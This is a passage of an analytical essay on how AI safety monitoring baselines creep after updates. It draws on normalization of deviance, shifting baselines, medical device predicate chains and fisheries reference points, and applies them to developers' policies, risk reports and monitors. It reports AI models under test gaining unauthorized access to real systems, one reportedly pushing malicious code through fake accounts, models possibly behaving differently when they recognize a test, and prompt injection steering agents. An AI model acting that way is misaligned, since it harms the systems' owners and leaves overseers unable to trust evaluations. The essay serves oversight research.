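In two further simulations, where the company retrained on more data or proposed large improvements, final accuracy was about the same under every rule that allowed updates. It was far above that of the original version, and no rule produced serious creep. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation only 50 times, but that is enough for differences as large as those in the table. The main limitation is that they chose the sequences of updates themselves, so they showed that a stepwise rule can lose 7 points, but not how often real companies propose updates of that kind.

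They also mostly assumed that the patients stayed the same. When they let the ranking of versions change over time, even the strictest rule failed, ending at 63 percent sensitivity when the original version would have had 77 percent. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), takes up this problem and points out that the earlier methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. The same condition mattered most in the drug simulations. A chatbot is unlikely to meet it for long, since people keep finding new ways to phrase harmful requests.

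### Chains of approved devices

The FDA's older system for clearing medical devices, the 510(k) process, is an example of stepwise comparison. A company can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device, and so on.

*Left to Their Own Devices*, an article on US device review, traces one such chain. A test for finding where in the body a cancer had started was cleared in 2008, with a program for diagnosing autoimmune disorders as its predicate. That program's predicate was a 1995 system that tested people for illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database. The article calls the result "predicate creep".

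The same has happened with AI products in some areas. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the predicates of 98 AI devices that help doctors read medical images. The 25 that help with diagnosis all descended from two devices, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures. Transpara, which looks for breast lesions, had the bone-fracture device as its predicate, and then became the most common predicate for later devices of its type. The maker of another product, which detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound, claimed it was equivalent to one that looked for breast lesions on ultrasound.

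But Youssef and colleagues found no such mismatches among the other 73 devices. Of these, 67 move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and all 67 descend from a single product, so a chain of stepwise comparisons can grow long without drifting.

The chains of predicates also grow quickly. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 AI devices authorized in 2024. The typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, and companies rarely used the same one twice. About a third of the predicates did not use AI at all. An earlier study of devices cleared from 2019 to 2021, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), traced more than a third of them back to devices without AI and found that the task often changed along the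 chains in radiology.

This evidence is about what the devices are for, and a device's purpose can change without its quality falling. A program for finding breast cancer may be excellent even though its predicate was for broken bones. The 2023 study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components, which is mildly reassuring, although a slightly less accurate program might never cause a recall. The chains do show that an official process can approve a series of comparisons that each look reasonable, even when the first and last devices have very little in common.

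### Measuring creep in real models

Measuring how much baselines creep in practice requires testing the same behavior across a long series of real model versions. The simulations can't show this because the researchers chose the size and direction of the steps, and the predicate studies didn't measure accuracy. Staff would run one set of harmful requests on every version, then compare each result with both the original score and the previous one. With a few thousand test cases per version, twelve versions would be enough to distinguish a steady loss of 0.8 points per update from random steps of the same size.

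The scores would be comparable only if the set of requests stayed the same. But if engineers train new versions on those requests, or on close copies, the score could hold steady while the model gets worse at refusing unfamiliar ones.

The scoring has to stay the same too. Nesen and colleagues built a module at Target that keeps a history of scores and alert rates and flags sudden or gradual changes in either the judge or the recommendation system. Their comparison of judges shows why both need monitoring. If a company replaces the judge in the same month as the chatbot and the refusal rate drops by 2 points, the chatbot may be refusing less often, or the new judge may be stricter about what counts as a refusal. To find out which, staff would need the old chatbot's answers so that the new judge could score them too.

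## How well does each account fit organizations that re-baseline AI monitoring?

Normalization of deviance fits part of what AI developers have published about their safety policies, but the biggest changes since July 2026 have mostly been in the opposite direction. Shifting baseline syndrome is a plausible hazard because developers quickly retire models and replace tests, but nobody has shown that their staff have lost track of how earlier models behaved. There is hardly any public evidence for either account in the monitoring baselines themselves, which are the error rates and alert thresholds that staff reset after an update.

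A series of small losses in monitoring wouldn't show which account fits, because comparing each change only with the previous state can produce such a series by itself. We also need to know what a developer's staff knew about the old standard and why they let it change.

### The case for normalization

Barkett and colleagues base their argument on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the *Challenger* disaster, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms in those disasters and see all four at the leading AI developers.

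| Mechanism | How it works | What they point to in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Safety work seems to get in the way, and people who urge caution have to prove their case | Competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from prior success | People take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | Good test scores and earlier releases without incident |
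| Structural secrecy | Warnings don't reach the people who decide | Separate safety and product teams; safety researchers who resigned publicly |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators and companies become partners | Developers write, run and enforce their own evaluations |

The 737 MAX is the closest of the three cases to a system that staff approve again after every update. Boeing wrote software to push the plane's nose down on the rare occasions when it rose steeply. During development, the company gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. In both crashes, the sensor data were faulty and the pilots couldn't override the software.

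Still, the four mechanisms are conditions in which normalization could happen, so finding them doesn't show that it has. Any company with competitors is under production pressure, and air traffic controllers have kept a strict standard despite plenty of pressure. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases can't show how often the mechanisms lead to failure. For wider support, they cite a review by Sedlar and colleagues, who called their own model untested.

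In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that describes something closer to what Vaughan saw. Language models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker has hidden other instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Companies still let models take consequential actions based on such material. Most of the time this goes well, and companies relax or drop human review because "it worked last time."

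This has most of the parts of Vaughan's process: a known danger, a departure from caution and reassurance from harmless outcomes. Suppose staff check every action that an AI agent proposes and find nothing wrong with the first 500. By the same calculation as for the shuttle flights, the share of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.6 percent, or 60 a day for an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day. Even that limit holds only if later actions are like the earlier ones. Unlike an O-ring, an attacker can wait until the checks stop, so a quiet period is weaker evidence of security than a safe flight was of a sound joint. Rehberger's essay is a practitioner's observation, though, and testing it would require finding companies that cut back human review and establishing what persuaded them.

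### Anomalies that are hard to read

NASA's inspectors could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch. With AI, Barkett and colleagues admit, it is often unclear whether odd behavior is an anomaly. They think this adds to the concern, because people can't correct anomalies they don't recognize. But it also makes the term "normalization of deviance" harder to apply. The engineers Vaughan studied saw the damage and argued about what it meant, whereas staff who can't distinguish an anomaly from ordinary behavior haven't accepted an anomaly as normal.

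Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, agreed that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Anthropic might have improved the training, or the newer models might have recognized that they were in a test. If training explains the improvement, staff can reasonably record the lower rate of bad behavior as the new baseline. If the models recognized the test, that rate would reflect their behavior under observation, and staff would be comparing live behavior with the wrong number.

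Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI developers know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The developers employ large safety teams, and some are the most prominent public commentators on the dangers of their own products. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't prevent normalization while the structures that produce it remain. They acknowledge that this is hard to verify, but the *Columbia* accident gives it some support, because it happened seven years after Vaughan's book was published.

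### Learning or normalizing?

Barkett and colleagues propose testing whether a developer's policy revisions follow safety news or competitors' moves. They expect a developer that is learning to qualify or strengthen the thresholds at which a model needs more protection. If it is normalizing, its language should become more permissive, and clauses that let it adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched. They haven't carried out the test, but the public record allows a rough attempt.

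Two revisions are evidence of normalization. One is the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, which allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to acknowledging any such change publicly and to keeping its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Those conditions limit the damage, but the clause is still the kind of change the test is meant to detect.

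Then in February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections it intends to have as its models become more capable. Nathan Calvin, a critic, objected that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk (discussed in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. More generally, he argued that a company has much more influence on industry standards if it is at the frontier.

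A unilateral commitment applies whatever competitors do, so dropping one makes a company's standard depend partly on its competitors' standards. Under the test, this counts toward normalization. But Anthropic made the change in a single, published decision, and its managers knew what they were giving up. Vaughan's theory is about people who stop seeing a departure as a departure, so it doesn't describe a company that knowingly lowers a standard because it no longer wants to be bound when others aren't, though that may also be a mistake.

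OpenAI's revisions since July 2026 look much more like learning. That month, AI agents it was testing broke into another company's systems. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed new safeguards to the incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and began rewriting its safety rules, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources toward safety.

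In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, which required stronger safeguards for Astra. Later that month, OpenAI paused its most capable models again after one gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

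By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was training frontier models without internet access. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has gone online, and staff can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds.

NASA kept waiving its own launch constraint after the ring failed on flight 51-B, whereas OpenAI stopped after a break-in at another company. This contrast is the best evidence against applying Vaughan's theory wholesale to AI developers, but it is weaker than it looks. Her theory allows for organizations that halt work when a danger is obvious, as NASA did over the cracked fuel duct, and the break-in was a very obvious warning. Stopping also doesn't rule out later drift, since NASA tightened its procedures after *Challenger* and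 then let them slacken in the 1990s.

The harder test is how developers treat weak signals. Anthropic had its own incidents in 2026, when models under test gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had described both of these model failings in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

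So staff had seen the behavior and written it down before it caused trouble outside the company. Of everything the developers have published, this comes closest to the O-ring reports. It doesn't establish normalization, because a company that means to fix a problem also starts by writing it down. Normalization would mean that staff treated the amount of bad behavior in one model as a reason to accept the same amount in the next. To check that, a researcher would need the rates recorded for each model and the reasoning behind each release.

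Even a complete version of Barkett and colleagues' test would be hard to interpret with so few revisions. If a coder found that six out of eight had followed safety news, chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable about one time in seven, assuming that each revision was equally likely to follow either kind of event. The two kinds of event also overlap. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in August 2026 that they had slowed reinforcement learning. Both had incidents to respond to, but slowing down also puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rival is doing the same. The test also counts a "qualified" threshold as learning, but staff might have qualified it to let a model through.

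### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also publishes estimates of the danger from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, would take actions that contribute to a catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 rating for misalignment was also "very low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating to "low" in August and attributed the change to the incidents.

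Anthropic's staff changed the old rating and treated the incidents as inconsistent with it. This favors the learning account over normalization, because we would expect staff who were normalizing the incidents to keep the rating and explain why the incidents were compatible with it.

However, a rating measures risk, not the company's tolerance for it. A company that was content to operate at "very low" and then carried on in the same way at "low" would have accepted more risk while reporting it honestly. NASA did something like this when it relabeled foam loss an "accepted risk" and launched anyway. Anthropic, by contrast, slowed some training and changed its security. But the ratings can't show whether its tolerance has changed unless the company also states which rating would make it stop.

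Some of the comparisons behind the ratings are stepwise and others are anchored. Anthropic made a stepwise comparison when it described an unreleased model, Model 2, as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 but a smaller leap than an earlier model had been. For the danger that AI will speed up AI research, it used an anchored comparison, which was whether the pace of progress had doubled relative to the time before AI was helping. The company judged that this hadn't happened, though with less confidence than before.

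METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the company's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since February, a change listed near the start of its *Risk Report* (2026). Someone looking for normalization should first check for thresholds that move just as the readings approach them.

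Anthropic may have changed the threshold for an innocent reason. METR (2026) criticized the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and a threshold based on the pace of progress would address that criticism. Applying the February threshold to the July models would show whether any of them crossed it without crossing the new one.

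#### Experience with earlier models

False assurance from prior success might apply to one part of the August report. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment, and one is its experience with earlier models. The other three are based on experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, the training the models actually received, and direct tests of the models.

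The strength of the evidence from earlier models depends on how likely it is that someone would have noticed a problem in them. Suppose a company has tested ten models and found no severe misalignment. If its tests always detect the problem, up to about 26 percent of such models could be severely misaligned without making this result surprising, by the same reasoning as for the shuttle. If the tests detect the problem only half the time, the limit rises to 52 percent. Both figures overstate the evidence because they treat the ten models as independent, while engineers normally build each new model with many of the same methods as the last.

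In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the "low" rating as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, a long record of models that passed is weak reassurance, and it will get weaker as the models' abilities grow, because their main reason for agreeing will no longer hold.

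METR had reached a similar conclusion about the February report's section on automated research. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the "very low" rating, citing its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field. The lack of reports is another argument from nothing having happened, but a fairly good one, because the automation of a major field would be hard to miss, unlike hidden misalignment.

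#### Is outside oversight eroding?

For the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. At least on paper, this strengthens outside review rather than eroding it. Anthropic also gave the evaluators equipment and office space, and Barkett and colleagues would point to the 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf. Importantly, METR's staff don't work for Anthropic, but long collaboration could still make them less critical.

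Wider access hasn't made the evidence public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, on the grounds that it could help other developers. This isn't structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, because Anthropic withheld the information deliberately and METR disclosed the redactions. But people outside the company still have to rely on METR's judgment, much as NASA's top officials relied on the engineers below them.

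### Has anyone forgotten how earlier models behaved?

In Pauly's account, scientists lose a baseline over the course of a career. This could happen faster at a company that updates its AI model every month. An engineer who joins will see twelve versions in the first year but won't have seen any of the earlier ones. If the people who remember those earlier versions leave, newcomers may take the current error rate as normal.

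Several well-known safety researchers left leading AI developers between 2024 and 2026. Barkett and colleagues report that some of them said standards had eroded over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. These researchers fit Pauly's account, in which the longest-serving people worry most. But they chose to leave and to speak publicly, so they aren't a fair sample of long-serving staff. Nobody seems to have asked newer staff what they know about earlier models, the way researchers asked Yangtze fishers about the paddlefish.

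Written records help counter this sort of amnesia, as they may for managers of British nature reserves. Anyone can compare the wording of the October 2025 risk report with that of the August 2026 one. But a risk report gives a judgment about a model, and it doesn't show how the model would behave on the tests that staff will want to use two years later.

#### Retired models

A developer can run new tests on a retired model if it has kept the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), whereas marine biologists can't take new measurements of the sea as it was in 1920. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Outside researchers usually can't run new tests on a model after its developer retires it.

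Saving a model's weights may not be enough to recover a baseline, because its behavior in use also depends on its instructions, the tools it can operate and the filters around it. Staff would need to keep those too. Saving the weights also doesn't ensure that anyone will use the old model for comparison.

#### Stored logs

Anthropic has already used logs to correct its view of its own past. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August, staff went through some transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same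 four incidents and no others as serious.

A count of known incidents made between January and August would therefore have been too low, as NASA's count of foam losses was, even though nobody had forgotten anything. Anthropic used the transcripts to correct its figure seven months later, which it could not have done by surveying staff about their memories. The transcripts record only what earlier models did on the tasks they were given, so they are less useful for working out how those models would have handled a new task.

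#### Worn-out tests

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Once the best models all score close to 100 percent, the benchmark has saturated. Researchers can no longer use it to tell which model is better, so they replace it with a harder one. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks have saturated, according to a cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's researchers have the same problem. The full title of a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, ends with "and are getting harder to measure".

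Replacing a benchmark breaks the record. If a model scores 95 percent on the old test and 30 percent on the new one, its successor's 70 percent on the new test can't be set beside any earlier figure. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark on one scale. In a simplified form of their method, a model's expected score is

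1 / (1 + *e*^−(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's ability and *D* the benchmark's difficulty. The first model's two scores imply that its ability is 2.94 units above the difficulty of the old test and 0.85 below that of the new one, so the new test is 3.79 units harder. The successor's 70 percent puts it 0.85 above the new test, and therefore 4.64 above the old one. It would be expected to score about 99 percent there, even if nobody ever ran that test on it.

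This recovers a lost comparison, but it still compares tests step by step. Each link depends on models that were run on both tests, and small errors in the links could add up over a long series. The scale also measures general ability. Engineers can change how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests without making it more capable, so a refusal rate might not fit on such a scale at all.

Replacing benchmarks and retiring models make the past harder to know, but the fisheries scientists Pauly described also assumed that what they knew of the past was complete. A team that replaces a saturated benchmark with a harder one knows that the earlier test existed.

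### Resets that neither account describes

Vaughan's sequence begins with a signal of danger. When a monitoring tool resets its baseline automatically, nobody sees such a signal, because the software removes the difference between the old and new versions before anyone can notice it. The person who turned the setting on may have made a poor choice, but they made it only once and without seeing any particular loss of performance. Normalization could begin only if staff saw the difference, approved the new baseline anyway, and relied on that approval the next time.

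The baseline can also drift without anyone forgetting the original error rate. The engineer who chose the setting may remember that rate and assume the software still uses it.

Many resets also have no earlier safety standard to depart from. Cotra, who writes about AI risk, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that outsiders could check. Barkett and colleagues similarly point out that industry practice becomes the baseline where no mature standard exists, and they reasonably take this as grounds for more concern. But NASA's engineers had a standard to depart from, since they began with a tolerance of zero for gas damage. If a company has never decided how many harmful requests its chatbot may answer, "deviance" is the wrong word for a rise from 20 in 1,000 to 28,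 because the rise doesn't breach any standard.

Developers' policies contain standards, but it isn't always clear which one applies. In 2026, for example, OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers models under the European Union's AI Act. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Someone testing for normalization would have to choose one definition and keep to it.

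### Evidence about policies and evidence about baselines

Nearly everything above concerns policies, ratings and incidents. The few published facts about monitoring mostly concern gaps in it. The blog post on Anthropic's August report describes a gap in the company's classifiers, or automated filters, that went unnoticed for eleven months. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it also raised its earlier risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another disclosure, that agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody was monitoring them.

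These gaps can distort a baseline, because a record compiled while a filter isn't working properly can make a system look safer than it is. But a gap that nobody noticed doesn't fit either account, since nobody accepted a departure from a standard or forgot what earlier conditions were like. Researchers studying re-baselining would need successive alert thresholds, the dates they changed and the reasons staff gave, but developers don't publish these as a series.

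| What each account requires | Policies and risk reports | Monitoring baselines |
|---|---|---|
| **Normalization:** people knew an earlier standard | Yes, for written thresholds and commitments to pause | Only where someone wrote down an acceptable rate |
| They accepted departures repeatedly | Mixed; two looser policies, then much tightening in 2026 | Unknown |
| Later acceptances relied on earlier ones | Possibly, where experience with earlier models supports a rating | Automatic under stepwise settings, so not evidence of anyone's judgment |
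| They came to see the departures as tolerable | Suggestive at most, from problems described in earlier system cards | Unknown |
| **Shifting baselines:** an independent record shows real change | Yes, in published versions | Obtainable from logs and saved models |
| Staff don't know the earlier state | Unlikely for published policies | Plausible, but nobody has asked them |
| They would judge differently if they knew | Unknown | Unknown |

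The policy column doesn't show what belongs in the baseline column. A company that can halt a training job in 35 seconds might still base this month's alert threshold on last month's model, and one that has dropped a commitment to pause might check every update against the same test.

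## When should a baseline be moved, and how can the old one be kept in view?

An organization should move a baseline when there has been a lasting change, with an identifiable cause, in the thing being measured or the world around it. It should not change its limit on acceptable harm without a separate case for doing so. These rules are hard to apply because people who have just missed a target have the most to gain from deciding that the world has changed. Fisheries managers have argued about this for years, and they have far more public data than anyone has on AI monitoring.

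### When a fixed reference misleads

Some fish stocks can shrink even when nobody fishes them. The New England Fishery Management Council's *Key Literature Related to Dynamic Reference Points* (2026) summarizes a 2014 study of three cod stocks off Canada. In good conditions, the spawning fish in an unfished stock could increase by 20 to 30 percent. In poor conditions, two of the three had growth rates near or below zero. If managers kept a target from the good years for those two stocks, they could miss it even after closing the fishery completely.

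Yellowtail flounder on Georges Bank, off New England, are in a similar position. Fishing probably caused the original decline, but boats have caught few of them since the late 1990s and the stock is still small. Researchers mainly blame warmer water near the seabed. They think the stock could grow again, though probably not enough to support past catches, and they recommend changing the reference points to match.

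NEFMC's *Dynamic Reference Points State of Play* (2026) cites an analysis of 84 US fish stocks, more than half of which had changed over time in how many young fish they produced. Keeping a fixed target for such a stock is risky because the old conditions may not return. Moving the target without good reason is also risky. Lowering it makes a depleted stock look healthier, so boats may deplete it further, while raising it may lead managers to impose an unnecessary rebuilding plan.

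### How a lower target can allow more fishing

Many fisheries use a harvest control rule, a formula that sets how heavily boats may fish based on the stock's size. *Unintended consequences of climate-adaptive fisheries management targets* (Szuwalski, Hollowed and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that lets boats take a fixed share of the stock each year while it is above a target size. Below the target, the permitted share falls in a straight line, reaching zero at a fifth of the target.

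Their simplest simulation has a stock that grows by 25 percent a year when it is small, in a sea that can support 1,000 units of fish. After fifty years the sea can support only 500. The target is half of what the sea can support, so a manager who adapts to the new conditions lowers it from 500 to 250. In this model the best share to take is half the growth rate, or 12.5 percent, and it doesn't change. The formula then gives these permitted shares:

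| Current stock | Share boats may take, old target (500) | Share boats may take, new target (250) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| 300 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 200 | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 0 (fishery closed) | 3.1% |

The sea now supports half as many fish, yet under the new target the manager lets boats take more of them. With 300 units left, the permitted catch doubles. With 100 left, the fishery stays open, though the old target would have closed it.

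Szuwalski and colleagues also simulated 539 real fish populations, in which the sea's capacity for each either rose or fell by about half. Adapting the targets increased the total catch by only 3 percent, while keeping the old ones left 8 percent more fish in the sea. Nearly all of the difference came from the declining populations, where adapting the targets increased the catch by 10 percent but left the populations 34 percent smaller. In a more detailed model of snow crab in the Bering Sea, adapted targets gave 19 percent higher catches in the 2030s. From 2050 onward, the old targets gave 10 percent higher catches and left 28 percent more crab.

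They suggest keeping the existing targets as an initial default, though they accept that a fixed target can stop matching what the stock is able to produce. In 2018 Australian managers revised the targets for a fish called jackass morwong after the number of young had apparently fallen, and the revision led to heavier fishing and heated debate. Managers of the depleted jack mackerel in the South Pacific instead kept targets close to the old ones to give the stock a better chance of rebuilding.

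Collie, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity*, got the opposite result. They applied fixed and moving rules to plausible histories of three stocks. The moving rules kept more fish in the sea during poor periods and produced larger catches in good ones.

Part of the disagreement may come from what changed in each study. The worldwide simulation changed only how much the sea could support, whereas Collie and colleagues studied stocks in which the relationship between the number of adults and the number of young varied over time. In the simple model, if the growth rate halves while the sea can still support 1,000 units, the target size stays at 500 but the best share to take falls from 12.5 to 6.25 percent. A manager who adapts then fishes less at every stock size.

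The formula used to set the target also matters. When Szuwalski and colleagues simulated more crab dying of natural causes, the recommended fishing rate rose, because the shortcut managers use to calculate it favors catching crab before they die of something else. Collie and colleagues attribute the benefits they found to dropping such shortcuts once they no longer fit.

Updating a baseline can be cautious or reckless. An AI team can find out which by running the proposed rule on old data, including a period when things went wrong, and checking how much more harm it would have allowed. Collie and colleagues suggest that moving rules are likely to do better when a change in productivity is large, lasts for decades and leads to a quick response. A fixed rule does better when the signal is weak compared with year-to-year variation, or when the assessment takes a long time. A monthly update with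 a few hundred test cases often provides only a weak signal.

### How often the goalposts move

In *Moving reference point goalposts and implications for fisheries sustainability*, Silvar-Viladomiu, Minto and colleagues (2021) compiled the history of reference points set through the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises on fish stocks in the northeast Atlantic. Between 2011 and 2019, scientists changed at least one reference point for 50 stocks, or 64 percent of those with suitable records. Among the larger changes, the recommended limit on fishing pressure rose by 74 percent for North Sea cod in 2015 and fell by 73 percent for an Iberian sardine stock in 2019.

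Fishery scientists express a stock's status as a ratio, such as current fishing pressure divided by the recommended level. If a new assessment multiplies the estimate of fishing pressure by *γ* and the recommended level by *δ*, the status changes by

*γ*/*δ* − 1

If the estimate stays the same and the recommended level falls by 10 percent, the ratio of the estimate to the recommended level rises by about 11 percent. Changes in the two mostly didn't cancel, although many people had assumed they usually would because new information would affect both. Over the full history of the stocks, changes in the reference points altered the stocks' recorded status more than changes in the estimates did.

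The changes had no overall direction, so there is no sign that scientists were systematically making stocks look better. Scientists had revised the definition they used in about 40 percent of the changes to recommended fishing pressure, and had changed the years of data on young fish in only 11 percent, so a changing sea was not the most common reason. Several revisions often happened at once, so these figures don't isolate causes. Still, people evidently move reference points for many reasons unrelated to the condition of what they are measuring.

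The same formula works for an AI monitor. After its update, the complaint sorter described at the start got 5 percent of emails wrong instead of 4, and resetting its baseline moved the alert limit from 6 to 7 percent. The error rate therefore rose from 67 to 71 percent of the limit, an increase of about 7 percent. Measured against the old limit, it rose by 25 percent. A manager who sees only the first comparison will miss most of the change. Silvar-Viladomiu and colleagues recommend treating reference points as a series with its own history, so that readers can see when the limit moved as well as when the measurement did.

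### What should count as evidence of a real change?

Accepting that conditions have changed can suit the people in charge. In a 2015 paper that NEFMC summarizes, Neil Klaer and colleagues asked whether scientists were "letting managers off the hook". Managers are not to blame for a low fish stock if the sea has become less productive, but they may have to close the fishery if it hasn't. Klaer and colleagues therefore wanted scientists to score the evidence systematically, including whether the model's assumptions could have produced the apparent change and whether independent studies offered an explanation.

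US government scientists have published criteria for the same decision in Methot, Karp and colleagues (2025), *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination*. By NEFMC's account, the criteria are a consistent change in the environment, similar responses in several stocks, evidence that the old conditions are unlikely to return, and a stock that fails to respond when fishing changes. If a stock doesn't recover after fishing stops, something else is probably keeping it low.

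An AI developer that has kept its old model can run this test much better by giving that model today's inputs. Suppose the old complaint sorter got 4 percent of emails wrong last year and the new one gets 5.5 percent of this month's emails wrong. If the old model also gets about 5.5 percent of this month's emails wrong, the emails have become harder and there is a good case for recording a new baseline. If it still gets 4 percent wrong, the update made the sorter worse. To measure either model's error rate, staff need correct answers for this month's emails, and producing them is the largest part of the work.

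Experts disagree about whether managers must understand why conditions changed before they revise a reference point. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization requires this understanding. A 2024 workshop in New England concluded that an explanation was preferable but not essential, as long as the cause was environmental and not the size of the stock. The stricter rule seems right when a reset would allow more harm, since the people asking for it may benefit from an easy explanation. When a reset would tighten a limit, a well-measured change may be enough, even if it is unexplained.

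The cod stock in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence collapsed in the 1990s and hasn't recovered. In a 2026 paper summarized by NEFMC, François Turcotte and colleagues tested several ways of setting the level below which the stock suffers serious harm. Methods based on recent conditions tended to put that level too low, which made the stock look healthier than it was. They call this a form of shifting baseline syndrome, although the scientists had the older data and the shift came from how the level was calculated.

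#### Factory limits and climate normals

Engineers who use control charts have a similar problem when a process shifts and the old control limits no longer describe it. The statistician Donald Wheeler advises recalculating the limits only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

- Is the process behaving in a distinctly different way?
- Do people know why?
- Is the new behavior desirable?
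- Do they intend and expect it to continue?

The question about desirability does the most to prevent creep. If a chatbot's refusal rate falls from 98 to 96 percent after an update, staff may know exactly why and expect the new rate to continue, but the decline is still unwelcome. Under Wheeler's rule, they keep the old limits, so the chart keeps signaling until someone fixes the model.

Meteorologists don't follow this rule. They moved the climate normal forward while keeping the fixed 1961–1990 one, even though few people would call the warming desirable. The difference makes sense because a weather service, unlike a factory, can't fix what it measures. When a model gets worse, AI developers can roll it back or retrain it, so they should respond as a factory would. But they can't stop users from writing in new languages or phrasing requests in new ways. For changes like these, a second,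 updated baseline is more useful than an alarm that never stops.

Fisheries researchers have also recommended keeping two reference points. A 2019 study by Aaron Berger, summarized by NEFMC, compared fixed and moving reference points for 18 groundfish stocks on the US West Coast. The two usually differed by less than 10 percent, but the gap was sometimes as large as 72 percent or wide enough to change what managers had to do. Berger encourages managers to use a fixed reference point for historical context and a moving one for what the stock can currently support. The second needs little attention unless the two diverge, in which case someone has to explain why.

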